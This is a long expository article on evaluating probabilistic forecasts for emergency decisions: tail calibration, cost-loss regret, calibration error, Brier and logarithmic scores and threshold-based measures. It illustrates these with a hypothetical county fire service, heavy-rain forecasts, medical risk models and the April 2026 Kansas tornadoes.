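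After-action reviews begin with a disaster, so they can't measure calibration. The Los Angeles Fire Department's review of the Palisades Fire could establish who knew what and which vehicles stood empty. But judging whether fire weather warnings there are too frequent or too rare also requires counting all the warnings that weren't followed by a large fire.

### Forecasts that fail only for extremes

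Many services receive forecasts that give a probability for every possible value of an amount, such as tomorrow's rainfall. They can use these to find the chance of exceeding whatever level causes them trouble. The standard calibration check covers the forecast's whole range. For instance, rainfall should exceed the forecast median on half of all days and the 90th percentile on one day in ten. Because most days in any record are ordinary, a forecast can pass this check and still give the wrong probabilities for rain heavy enough to flood streets.

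Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, devised a separate check for extremes. Let Y be the rainfall, t a high level such as 15 mm, and F(t) the forecast probability that rainfall will be t or less. The first requirement is that rainfall exceeds t as often as the forecasts imply:

P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)],

where E is the average over all forecasts. In practice an analyst divides the number of days above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The result should be close to 1, and a larger figure means underforecasting. The county's calibrated forecaster would get 79/79, or 1, and the one who halves every risk would get 79/39.5, or 2.

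The second requirement is that, on days when rainfall exceeds t, the amounts follow the distribution that the forecasts gave for such days. A forecaster could be right about the chance of more than 15 mm but expect 20 mm when 60 mm falls, which would leave a flood service badly prepared. Formally, Allen, Koh and colleagues require both properties to hold increasingly well as t approaches the highest possible value, but with real data they have to test the properties at particular values of t.

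One study applied the check to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm. Rainfall exceeds 15 mm on only about one day in 200. The raw forecasts, from a weather model run 51 times with slight variations, were poorly calibrated overall and worse for heavy rain. Statistical correction based on a logistic distribution, a common choice, made the forecasts look reliable overall, but they still gave too little probability to extremes. Correction based on a distribution designed for extreme values performed well both overall and for extremes.

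On the usual accuracy score, the logistic forecasts were about 1% better than the forecasts that handled heavy rain properly, so choosing by that score would have meant choosing the worse method. Formal tests still found faults in the better method's predictions of severity at 5 and 10 mm. Those tests treat all the forecasts as independent, although one storm can affect dozens of stations on the same day, so they probably overstate how strongly the data reject any of the methods.

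Training a model specifically for extremes can improve its tail calibration but worsen its overall calibration. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) forecast wind speeds in the United Kingdom. They added a penalty for poor tail calibration to the quantity that a model minimises during training. For a simple statistical model, this reduced the error in tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse. The model had been well calibrated overall to begin with, and in absolute terms the gain for strong winds was larger than the loss in overall calibration. For a type of neural network, the same penalty improved tail calibration by only 2% on average, while a score that gave extra weight to strong winds improved it by 49%.

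In the same study, Wessel and colleagues trained that neural network 100 times on identical data, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions had good overall calibration and nearly identical accuracy, but some were reasonably calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated. A fire chief buying forecasts therefore could not tell from a supplier's overall performance figures whether the forecasts were reasonably calibrated for strong winds.

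Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell days with extremes from days without them. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day passes the test of how often extremes occur. Scarce data also limits how high a threshold can be tested. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher wind speeds but had too few observations, and they note that winds above their chosen levels don't necessarily cause damage.

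### When prevention erases the event

All these checks compare forecasts with outcomes, which deployment is meant to change. Suppose the county's extra crews stop half of all would-be severe fires while they are still small. On the 120 days with a 15% forecast, the county will record 9 severe fires instead of 18, a frequency of 7.5%. On the 200 days with an 8% forecast, no extra crews are on duty, so it will still record 16 severe fires, or 8%.

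The reliability diagram now shows good forecasts below the threshold and severe overforecasting above it. The isotonic method would merge the two groups, since 7.5% is less than 8%, and give them a single frequency of 7.8%. If the county recalibrated its forecasts to match that record, the 15% days would fall below the threshold and the crews would stay at home. Without the extra crews, those days would have their full number of severe fires again the following season, as the original forecast correctly predicted.

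An analyst can't detect this from the diagram alone, because a forecaster who really exaggerates high risks would produce the same pattern. The remedy is to check the forecast against measures of the hazard that deployment can't alter, such as wind speed, humidity or river height, rather than against the harm. For the 1995 Dutch evacuation, for example, an analyst could fairly test a flood forecast against the height of the water, but not against the number of people who drowned.

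Even if a forecaster is always right about the wind, the county still needs to know how often such wind leads to a severe fire when no extra crews are present. It can estimate that from years before it began deploying, or from similar districts that don't deploy, provided that vegetation and housing haven't changed much. Warning systems also have to allow for how people will respond, which Allen, Bhend and colleagues think makes them intrinsically hard to evaluate.

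In principle, a service could also run an experiment. When the forecast is close to 10%, deploying and not deploying have nearly the same expected cost, so the chief could decide at random whether to deploy on some of those days and compare the results. But the comparison would need hundreds of days, and if a house burned down after a random decision not to deploy, the chief would find it very hard to explain that decision to the family.

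### The Kansas tornadoes of April 2026

On the evening of 13 April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City. The afternoon forecast had given no chance of tornadoes, according to Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*. KCUR's *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts* (2026) describes the forecast from early that day as "almost no chance". A single tornado proves the forecast wrong if forecasters meant exactly 0%, but not if they meant 1%. At 1%, tornadoes should follow on about one such occasion in a hundred, and over 300 independent occasions there is a 95% chance of at least one.

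The tornado outlook's lowest contour is 2%, so an area outside it could have a risk of 1.5% or almost none. Herman and colleagues had to count both as zero. Forecasters publish these maps for the whole country every day, so even if the maps are perfectly calibrated, a tornado will sometimes hit a town outside the lowest contour.

Other documents from that day show that forecasters hadn't ruled out tornadoes. In the Storm Prediction Center's *Mesoscale Discussion 0404*, Chalmers and Hart (2026) wrote at 3:53 p.m. that storms might not form, but that any storm lasting into the evening would bring a growing threat of tornadoes. They gave a 20% chance that the center would issue a watch, which tells people to be ready for severe storms. This was not the probability of a tornado, so anyone checking the forecast would have to compare it with whether the center issued a watch. They also wrote that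 any tornado would most likely have peak winds of 100 to 130 mph. At 6:05 p.m., in *Mesoscale Discussion 0409*, Thompson and Hart (2026) saw potential for a tornado-producing storm and raised the chance of a watch to 40%.

The worst tornado struck Ottawa at 7:23 p.m. with winds of 125 mph and injured three people, according to The Watchers' *NWS confirms EF-2 tornado hit Ottawa, Kansas, injuring 3 on April 13* (2026). The office of Rep. Davids, the local congresswoman, says the center had issued a watch just 30 minutes before the first touchdown in the area. A more urgent warning followed several minutes before the storm hit, and KCUR reports that it probably saved lives and that nobody was seriously hurt. Because the warning may have reduced the harm, anyone who judged the morning forecast by deaths would find little wrong with it. The miss still shows in a record of the tornadoes themselves,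 which the warning could not prevent.

The case also raised the question of whether American forecasts have become worse. Almost 600 employees left the National Weather Service in 2025 under pressure from the Trump administration. On the day of the tornadoes, staff didn't launch weather balloons until early afternoon across an area about 1,000 miles wide in and around the Southwest. John Morales, a television meteorologist, told KCUR that forecasting "has been degraded". The weather service replied that nearly all its launch sites were working normally and that its models showed no evidence of degradation. That doesn't settle the question, because accurate models don't guarantee well-calibrated tornado outlooks.

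One miss can't show whether forecast failures have become more common either. It gives investigators good reason to ask why the balloons stayed on the ground, but nobody knows what the missing measurements would have shown or whether forecasters would have changed their minds. KCUR mentions a similar surprise in Michigan a few weeks earlier, but both cases attracted attention because the forecasts had failed, and a list of only failures can't show a change in how often forecasts fail.

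A fair test would take every area that forecasters left blank in 2026, including the great majority where no tornado occurred, and compare how often tornadoes struck there with how often they struck blank areas in earlier years. It could also compare mornings with missing balloons to mornings when every station launched on time. The outlooks should be judged against their past record rather than perfect calibration, since Herman and colleagues found that tornado probabilities were already too low between 2009 and 2016, long before the staff cuts.

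## What forecasts that run too high or too low cost

A forecast can be wrong every day without costing a service anything, as long as the crews come in on the same days as they would have with the right probabilities. The cost of an error depends on the day's true risk, q. Deploying costs C and not deploying costs qL on average. If the service makes the more expensive choice, the difference is its regret. Since C equals tL, where t is the threshold C/L, the regret is:

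- (t − q)L for deploying when q is below t
- (q − t)L for not deploying when q is above t.

In the county, deploying on a day with an 8% risk costs (0.10 − 0.08) × $200,000 = $4,000 more than staying at home. Staying at home when the risk is 15% costs $10,000 more than deploying.

Neither formula includes the forecast probability, because it affects the cost only by changing the decision. On a day when the risk is 8%, a forecast of 12% costs the county $4,000, as does a forecast of 90%, but a forecast of 9% costs nothing. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about medical forecasts, which can support the best decisions at a given threshold even if they are badly calibrated elsewhere.

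Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, derive the same formula by comparing two forecasts of how severe an influenza season will be. One is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, so they get the same standard accuracy scores. When the two lead a health authority to different decisions, following the higher forecast costs L(C/L − p) more than following the lower one, where p is the true chance of a severe season. If p is above C/L, the difference is negative, so following the higher forecast costs less.

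### Where the asymmetry lies

The threshold is as low as 10% because a missed fire costs the county ten times as much as a false alarm. Raising the forecasts for the same reason would count the cost of misses twice. Each percentage point between the true risk and the threshold costs $2,000, whether the risk is above or below it.

*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) measures regret against a perfect forecast. The penalty is C for a false alarm and L − C for a miss, because even someone with perfect foresight would have paid for crews on the day of the fire. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses the same penalties divided by L. For the county, a false alarm costs $20,000 and a miss costs $180,000 by the first measure, so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. When the risk is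 10%, though, a quiet day is nine times as likely as a severe fire, so the expected penalties for deploying and not deploying are equal.

The true risk can be up to 90 points above the county's threshold but at most 10 points below it. Expected regret can therefore reach 180 when the county fails to deploy, but only 20 when it deploys needlessly.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, describe a patient with a forecast risk of 4% when doctors should treat at 5%. They argue for treating, because the possible benefit if the forecast is too low is much larger than the possible harm if it is too high. This holds only when the forecast could be far from the truth. If it could be wrong by up to 3 points, the true risk is between 1% and 7%. That is at most 4 points below the treatment threshold and 2 points above it, so not treating has the smaller possible error.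 If the forecast could be wrong by up to 15 points, the true risk is between zero and 19%. That is at most 5 points below the threshold and 14 points above it, so treating has the smaller possible error.

### A high forecaster and a low forecaster

Suppose the county can choose between two forecasters. Both rank the days correctly, but one always overstates the probability and the other always understates it.

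| True risk | Days | High forecaster | Low forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 4% | 1% |
| 8% | 200 | 12% | 4% |
| 15% | 120 | 22% | 8% |
| 30% | 50 | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 30 | 70% | 45% |

With a 10% threshold, the high forecaster's only costly error is on the 200 days with an 8% risk. Calling in the crews on those days costs 4,000 and prevents 16 fires that would have cost 3,200, so the total rises by 800, from 9,600 to 10,400. The low forecaster's only costly error is on the 120 days with a 15% risk, when the crews stay at home. This saves 2,400 but allows 18 fires that cost 3,600, so the total rises by 1,200, from 9,600 to 10,800. The low forecaster's largest error, 15 points on the most dangerous days, adds nothing to the total because the crews still come in.

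The department might still prefer the low forecaster. Compared with calibrated forecasts, the high forecasts add $4,000 to its overtime bill, while the low forecasts cut that bill by $2,400 and leave residents to bear most of the extra fire damage. The department also sees the saving sooner than the damage. If days are independent, ten days that each carry a 15% risk have about a one-in-five chance of passing without a severe fire. A chief who kept the crews at home on those days would have saved $200,000 and would have no reason yet to suspect the forecasts.

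*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a 2025 survey, defines a related loss that isolates the part of the regret due to poor calibration. It is the difference between what users get by taking the forecasts at face value and the most they could get from any rule for turning the same forecasts into actions. For the two forecasters this loss is 800 and 1,200, the same as the regret, because a chief who knew their habits could still pick out the right 200 days. For a forecaster who says 7.9% every day, the loss is zero, since never deploying is the best use of that forecast, but the regret is still 6,200, all of it due to a lack of discrimination.

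### How the ranking changes

The low forecaster is more expensive than the high one only for this combination of costs and weather. The next table varies the daily cost of the crews, which changes the threshold, and keeps everything else the same. It shows how much each forecaster adds, in thousands of dollars, to the lowest possible total cost at each threshold.

| Cost of crews per day | Threshold | High forecaster | Low forecaster |
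|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 0 | 1,200 |
| $20,000 | 10% | 800 | 1,200 |
| $22,000 | 11% | 1,200 | 960 |
| $36,000 | 18% | 720 | 0 |
| $50,000 | 25% | 0 | 500 |

If crews cost just $2,000 more a day, the high forecaster becomes the worse choice. At $50,000 a day, the low forecaster is worse again, because the threshold now falls between its 20% forecast and the 30% risk on the same days. A county choosing which forecaster to hire would have to work out the costs at its own threshold.

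Which forecaster costs more also depends on how many days fall at each level of risk. At the original 10% threshold, the high forecaster wastes $4,000 on each day with an 8% risk, and the low forecaster wastes $10,000 on each day with a 15% risk. The high forecaster therefore costs more if there are more than two and a half times as many 8% days as 15% days. If 40 of the county's 15% days had been 8% days instead, the high forecaster would have added $960,000 in costs and the low forecaster $800,000.

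### Heavy rain in New South Wales

Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared two real systems that forecast the probability of heavy rain one day ahead at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The official forecasts, which meteorologists edited, were too high, and the automated forecasts were too low. The researchers treated a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the warning threshold at 25%. They also gave errors about rain above 100 mm four times the weight of errors about rain above 50 mm.

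| | Official forecasts | Automated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 877 | 433 |
| Warnings with no heavy rain | 531 | 205 |
| Heavy rain with no warning | 178 | 296 |
| Share of total penalty due to misses | 49% | 87% |

The total penalties differed by less than 3%, a gap that chance could easily explain, but people would have received twice as many warnings under the official forecasts.

To estimate how much of the penalty came from poor calibration, the researchers found the threshold at which each system would have done best. A threshold of 34% would have reduced the penalty for the official forecasts by 7%, and one of 16% would have reduced the penalty for the automated forecasts by 3%. Because the researchers chose these thresholds using the same two years of data, the gains on new forecasts would probably be a little smaller. Most of the remaining penalty comes from the difficulty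 of predicting heavy rain.

### When a forecast is worse than none

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to study how overestimating or underestimating risk affects medical decisions. Each patient had one measurement, which tended to be higher in patients with the disease, and they calculated the patient's true risk from it. They varied how well the measurement separated sick patients from healthy ones, from barely better than guessing to almost perfectly, and set the share with the disease at 1%, 20% or 70%. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination.

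They then distorted the risks without changing the order of the patients. To make every risk too high or too low, they multiplied or divided its odds (the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease) by a constant of up to 7.4. In other versions, they made the risks too moderate or too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low in the extreme versions.

Van Calster and Vickers judged the resulting decisions by net benefit, which is the share of patients treated correctly minus the share treated needlessly, with each needless treatment weighted by t/(1 − t). At a threshold t of 10%, that weight is one-ninth. With calibrated forecasts, the county has 51 justified deployments and 149 false alarms per 1,000 days, so its net benefit is equivalent to 34.4 justified deployments with no false alarms. Each justified deployment is worth 180, so the net benefit is worth 6,200,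 the same amount the forecasts save compared with never deploying. The high forecaster loses 13% of that benefit and the low forecaster loses 19%.

Miscalibration reduced net benefit in the simulations, but by less when the forecasts discriminated well or the threshold was close to the disease rate. However, *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration of risks near the treatment threshold.

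Van Calster and Vickers call a forecast harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Forecasts that were too high were sometimes harmful at thresholds above the disease rate, and forecasts that were too low were sometimes harmful at thresholds below it. Forecasts that were too extreme could be harmful at thresholds above or below that rate. Forecasts that were too moderate reduced net benefit but were never harmful.

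*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains this pattern. Acting on a forecast beats never acting if events follow more than a share t of the alerts, and it beats always acting if events occur on less than a share t of the occasions without an alert. Forecasts that are always too low easily meet the first condition, because the true risk is above 10% whenever the forecast reaches 10%, but they may fail the second because too many fires occur on days without an alert. If forecasts are always too high, too few alerts may be followed by fires.

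The county's base rate is below its threshold, so only forecasts that are too high can do worse than having no forecast. Applying the distortions from the simulations to the county's true risks gives these results:

| Forecast odds | Days deployed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 times too high | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2.7 times too high | 400 | 10,400 |
| Correct | 200 | 9,600 |
| 2.7 times too low | 80 | 10,800 |
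| 7.4 times too low | 30 | 12,800 |

The county would do better never deploying, at a cost of 15,800, than following the forecaster in the top row. Forecasts that are too low cost more than forecasts that are too high when the distortion is small, but less when it is large. A needless deployment on a day with a 2% risk wastes only $16,000, far less than the $100,000 expected loss from leaving crews at home when the risk is 60%. Forecasts that are too high still cost more under the larger distortion because there are 600 days with a 2% risk and only 30 with a 60% risk.

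### Evidence from real patients

Real medical forecasts show the same effects. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a test of two heart-disease risk models on two million British patients. One model was well calibrated, while the other discriminated slightly better but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men and the second 206. According to Van Calster and Vickers, 8.7% of the men and 6.6% of the women developed the disease. At thresholds of about 20% and above, using the second model was worse than treating nobody.

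One model for testicular cancer estimates the chance that tissue remaining after chemotherapy is benign, in which case surgery would not help. Researchers developed it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue. In a test on 315 patients in Indiana, only 27% did, and the model's probabilities were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was benign, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than assuming that nobody's was. Correcting the probabilities fixed this, but the correction was fitted to the same 315 patients, so this was an easy test.

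A forecast can beat both simple policies and still waste money. Severe fires follow 17% of the high forecaster's alerts and 41% of the low forecaster's. They also occur on 2% and 5% of days without an alert, respectively. Both forecasters pass Hoessly's tests at the 10% threshold, although one wastes 800 and the other 1,200. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration should count as harmful in such cases too, if correcting it would substantially increase the benefit.

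### From patients to fire crews

An emergency service can also compare the threshold with the base rate, but it has to use the base rate for the days on which it consults the forecast. Suppose the county consults the forecast only in dry weather, on the 400 days when the risk is at least 8%. Severe fires occur on 67 of those days, or 17%, which is above the threshold. Deploying on all 400 days would cost 8,000, while following the low forecaster would cost 8,400. The low forecaster therefore saves the county money over the full 1,000 days but is worse than no forecast in dry weather.

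The medical results are a poorer guide to the size of the losses. Net benefit gives every needless treatment the same weight, however many there are. For a fire service, the 400th deployment may cost more than the first, because crews get tired and residents may stop trusting the alerts. The simulations also average results across half a million patients, whereas the county has only 79 severe fires on record. The low forecaster leaves 18 fires without extra crews. If one of them caused $2 million of avoidable damage instead of $200,000, that forecaster would add $3 million to the county's costs instead of $1.2 million.

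## What general calibration and accuracy scores capture

People comparing forecasts usually want a single number for each, so the common scores average errors over every probability the forecaster gives. But an error costs an emergency service money only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the service's threshold for deploying. A forecast with a good average score can therefore still be expensive to follow, and one with a poor score may add no cost.

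### Expected calibration error

To calculate the ECE, an analyst groups the days by forecast probability and finds the gap between forecast and observed frequency in each group. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of days:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ|,

where group k contains nₖ of the N days, pₖ is its forecast probability and oₖ is its observed frequency. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap.

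If the county chose by ECE, it would hire the forecaster that adds more to its costs. The low forecaster has an ECE of 0.032 and adds $1.2 million, while the high forecaster has an ECE of 0.036 and adds only $800,000. The high forecaster's ECE is larger mainly because it forecasts 4% instead of 2% on the 600 quietest days. That error has no effect on a service with a 10% threshold.

Two more forecasters show that a higher ECE can come with a lower cost. The small-error forecaster is wrong only on the 200 days with an 8% risk, when it forecasts 12%. Its ECE is only 0.008, but its forecasts lead the county to bring in crews on all 200 days, which costs 800 extra. The large-error forecaster forecasts 60% when the risk is 30% and 95% when the risk is 60%, and is otherwise right. Its ECE is 0.026, about three times as large, but it adds no cost because the crews should come in on those days anyway.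 The maximum calibration error is even more misleading, at 0.04 for the small-error forecaster and 0.35 for the large-error one.

A forecaster can also lower the ECE by giving less information. Forecasting 7.9% every day reduces the ECE to zero but is useless for choosing when to deploy.

The county's fires match the true risks exactly, but in a real 1,000-day record they would vary by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then typically have an ECE of about 0.014, which is larger than the small-error forecaster's entire error.

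ECE sets a ceiling on the cost of miscalibration. When an error changes the decision, the threshold lies between the forecast and the true risk, so the regret can't exceed L times the gap between them. Over 1,000 days, the low forecaster can cost a service with the county's L at most 0.0319 × $200,000 × 1,000, or about $6.4 million, whatever its threshold. At a 10% threshold, the actual cost is $1.2 million. The ceiling is useful when the ECE is tiny, but calibrated forecasts save the county only $6.2 million, so for an event this rare, an ECE of 0.03 doesn't rule out a worthless forecast.

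### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a severe fire follows and 0.09 if none does. For a forecast probability p, the logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the same forecast scores 1.20 or 0.36.

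Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true risk is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when p equals q.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under absolute rather than squared error, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero beats a person who gives each one-third, because the first person's errors add up to 1 and the second's to 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A county that graded its forecaster by absolute error would reward a forecast of 0% on every day with a risk below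 50%.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, so it resembles ECE but gives large gaps more weight. Lower reliability values are better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, and it is higher when a forecaster separates dangerous days from quiet ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and for the county it is 0.079 × 0.921, or 0.0728. The low forecaster's score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0021 − 0.0133 + 0.0728 = 0.0616.

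The table compares the county's forecasters. The last column shows how much each adds to the lowest possible cost of 9,600.

| Forecaster | ECE | Largest gap | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0.0595 | 0.216 | 0 |
| High | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.0614 | 0.225 | 800 |
| Low | 0.032 | 0.15 | 0.0616 | 0.228 | 1,200 |
| Small-error | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.0598 | 0.218 | 800 |
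| Large-error | 0.026 | 0.35 | 0.0677 | 0.242 | 0 |
| 7.9% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.0728 | 0.276 | 6,200 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both correctly rank the constant forecast last, even though its ECE is perfect. They also rank the high forecaster above the low one, which matches their ranking by cost. But they rank the small-error forecaster well above the large-error one, even though the large-error forecaster is better for this county.

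Even the correct ranking of the high and low forecasters is partly luck, because slightly more expensive crews would reverse the order of the two forecasters' costs without changing any of the scores. Score differences also give little idea of the money involved. Poor calibration accounts for only 3% of the low forecaster's Brier score but raises the county's costs by an eighth.

### Proper scores as sums over thresholds

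A proper score depends on costs, though not those of any particular service. In units of L, a false alarm costs a service with threshold θ an extra θ compared with perfect foresight, and a miss costs an extra 1 − θ. Now suppose there is one such service for every threshold between 0 and 1, all following the same forecast p, and add up their extra costs with a weight of 2 at each threshold.

If no event happens, every service with a threshold below p has raised a false alarm, and the total is

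∫₀ᵖ 2θ dθ = p².

If the event happens, every service with a threshold above p has missed it, and the total is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)².

These are the two values of the Brier score, so the score is the combined loss of services with every possible threshold, weighted equally. Ehm and colleagues give the general formula, in which other weights produce other proper scores. A weight of 1/[θ(1 − θ)] produces the logarithmic score, since the integral of 1/θ from p to 1 is −ln p.

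Any set of weights gives a proper score, because stating the true risk leads every service to its best decision. Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper score is also a weighted sum of this kind. ECE is not such a sum, and Hu and Wu (2024) prove in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that no proper score makes the loss from miscalibration equal to the ECE in every case.

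Levinstein concludes that the right score for someone depends on the decisions they expect to face. A forecaster who serves thousands of users with unknown costs has a good reason to use the Brier score. But the county faces the same decision every day, and the Brier score mostly reflects decisions that other people face. The next table shows how much of the calibrated forecaster's score comes from services with different thresholds.

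| Threshold | Share of Brier score | Share of logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% to 20% | 21% | 29% |
| 20% to 50% | 43% | 28% |
| Above 50% | 33% | 25% |

A third of the Brier score comes from services that would deploy only if the probability of a severe fire exceeded 50%, a higher threshold than any county with these costs would use.

The logarithmic score gives its greatest weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. That suits rare, destructive events slightly better, as the middle rows show, but makes the score extremely sensitive to forecasts of zero. If the forecast of no tornadoes near Kansas City on 13 April 2026 meant exactly 0%, its logarithmic score was infinite, and so was the forecasters' average for the year. The Brier score for the same miss is 1.

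The sum over thresholds also explains why the large-error forecaster scores so badly. Its reliability penalty comes entirely from services with thresholds between 30% and 95%, which deploy needlessly when they follow its forecasts. The small-error forecaster harms only services with thresholds between 8% and 12%, including the county.

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by plotting the average loss at each threshold separately. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, that forecast is at least as good for every service and on every proper score. The analyst has to compare the curves at only a finite number of thresholds. The calibrated forecaster beats the high and low forecasters on this test. The curves of the high and low forecasters cross several times, so neither is better for every service, and any single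 score that ranks one above the other favors some services over others.

Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, study essentially the same plot under the name Brier curve. The area under it is the Brier score. They add a second curve showing the lowest loss possible at each threshold if the user could choose the best cut-off for the same forecasts. The gap between the curves at each threshold is the loss from poor calibration for users with that threshold. In one of their simulated examples, with 10,000 cases, the gap is widest at thresholds around 30%. A service with a threshold of 10% could see from the plot, but not from the total area, whether poor calibration affects it.

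Net benefit, the measure from the medical studies, and the Brier curve lead to the same choice of forecast at any one threshold. Millard and Flach point out that differences in the height of the Brier curve can be compared across thresholds, but differences in net benefit can't.

A compromise is to average over a limited range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues do this with an adjusted logarithmic score for medical models, where doctors may agree on a range for the threshold but not on its exact value. For the county, a range from 5% to 20% would exclude most of the thresholds it will never use. The small-error forecaster would then correctly score worse than the large-error one. A service that knows its exact threshold can skip the averaging and use a measure such as relative economic value at that threshold alone.

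### The worst loss over all decisions

Hu and Wu account for unknown users by looking for the decision that miscalibration harms most, rather than averaging over decisions. For each decision, they measure how much regret would disappear if each forecast were replaced with the event's observed frequency when that forecast was issued. Their Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such amount across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Without that limit, scaling up the payoffs could make the loss arbitrarily large.

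Their opening example shows how ECE can exaggerate the harm for one user. On half the days, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, and it rains 20% of the time. On the other half, the forecast is 60%, and it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but anyone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% makes the same choices as with perfect calibration and loses nothing. A user with a threshold of 30% does lose, because they carry an umbrella on days when the chance is only 20%, so the CDL isn't zero.

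For all forecasts, Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The range between these limits is wide because the CDL depends on how the errors are spread across forecast values. If a forecaster always says 99% and the event always happens, the ECE is 0.01 and all of the error is at one forecast value. A user with a threshold just below 100% is affected by all of it, so the CDL is about as large as the ECE. Suppose instead that a forecaster uses every whole percentage equally often over 10,000 days, and each forecast is one point too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but errors at only about one forecast value affect any one user's decisions, so the CDL is at most 0.0008. The ECE is larger because it adds up errors that affect different users as if they all affected the same person.

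Hu and Wu show that the worst loss among choices between two actions, such as deploying or not, is at least half the CDL. The analyst can therefore vary only the threshold instead of searching through every possible decision. For the county's high forecaster, the worst loss is 0.0125, for a service with a threshold of 4%, which would deploy needlessly on the 600 quietest days. For the low forecaster it is 0.0091, for a service with a threshold just above 8%. By this measure the low forecaster is again the safer choice, although it costs the county more. The measure depends only on the service with the largest loss, which isn't the county.

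The measure is most useful to an organisation that publishes forecasts for many users, because a low CDL guarantees each of them a small loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) therefore calls it "actionable". CDL can be hard to estimate when forecasts take many different values and each occurs only a few times, so Gopalan, Stavropoulos and Talwar (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, limit the comparison to simpler ways of adjusting the forecasts.

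#### Forecasts that are almost calibrated

Machine learning researchers often prefer measures that change only slightly when the forecasts do. One is the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them calibrated. Another, the smooth calibration error, is always within a factor of two of that distance. Such measures can miss errors that matter a great deal to anyone who acts only when a forecast crosses a threshold.

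*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Changing every forecast to 50% would make them calibrated, so the distance to calibration is only 0.01%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 50%. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

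Their remedy is to add a little random noise to each forecast. The noise mixes the two kinds of day together, so the user does about as well as with a forecast of 50% every day. If the original distance to calibration is ε, the ECE and CDL after adding noise are at most of order √ε, so a distance of 0.0001 guarantees only errors of order 0.01 or less. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of the same kind can guarantee a better order.

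The method is designed for cases where the person adjusting the forecasts can't see the outcomes. A fire service with a long record of outcomes would do much better by noticing that it rains when the forecast is 49.99%. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) notes more generally that smoothly calibrated forecasts can do significantly worse than an adjusted version of the same forecasts.

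Real forecasters are unlikely to behave so perversely. But a service should still be wary of smooth measures if many of its forecasts fall near its threshold, because small errors there can change many decisions.

### A solar-flare model with an ECE of 0.016

*EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) presents a neural network that forecasts solar flares from magnetic measurements of the Sun's active regions. Strong flares can damage satellites and power systems. The model's hardest task is to estimate the probability of a flare of class M5 or stronger within 72 hours. Žilinskas and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 for this task and describe the probabilities as well calibrated.

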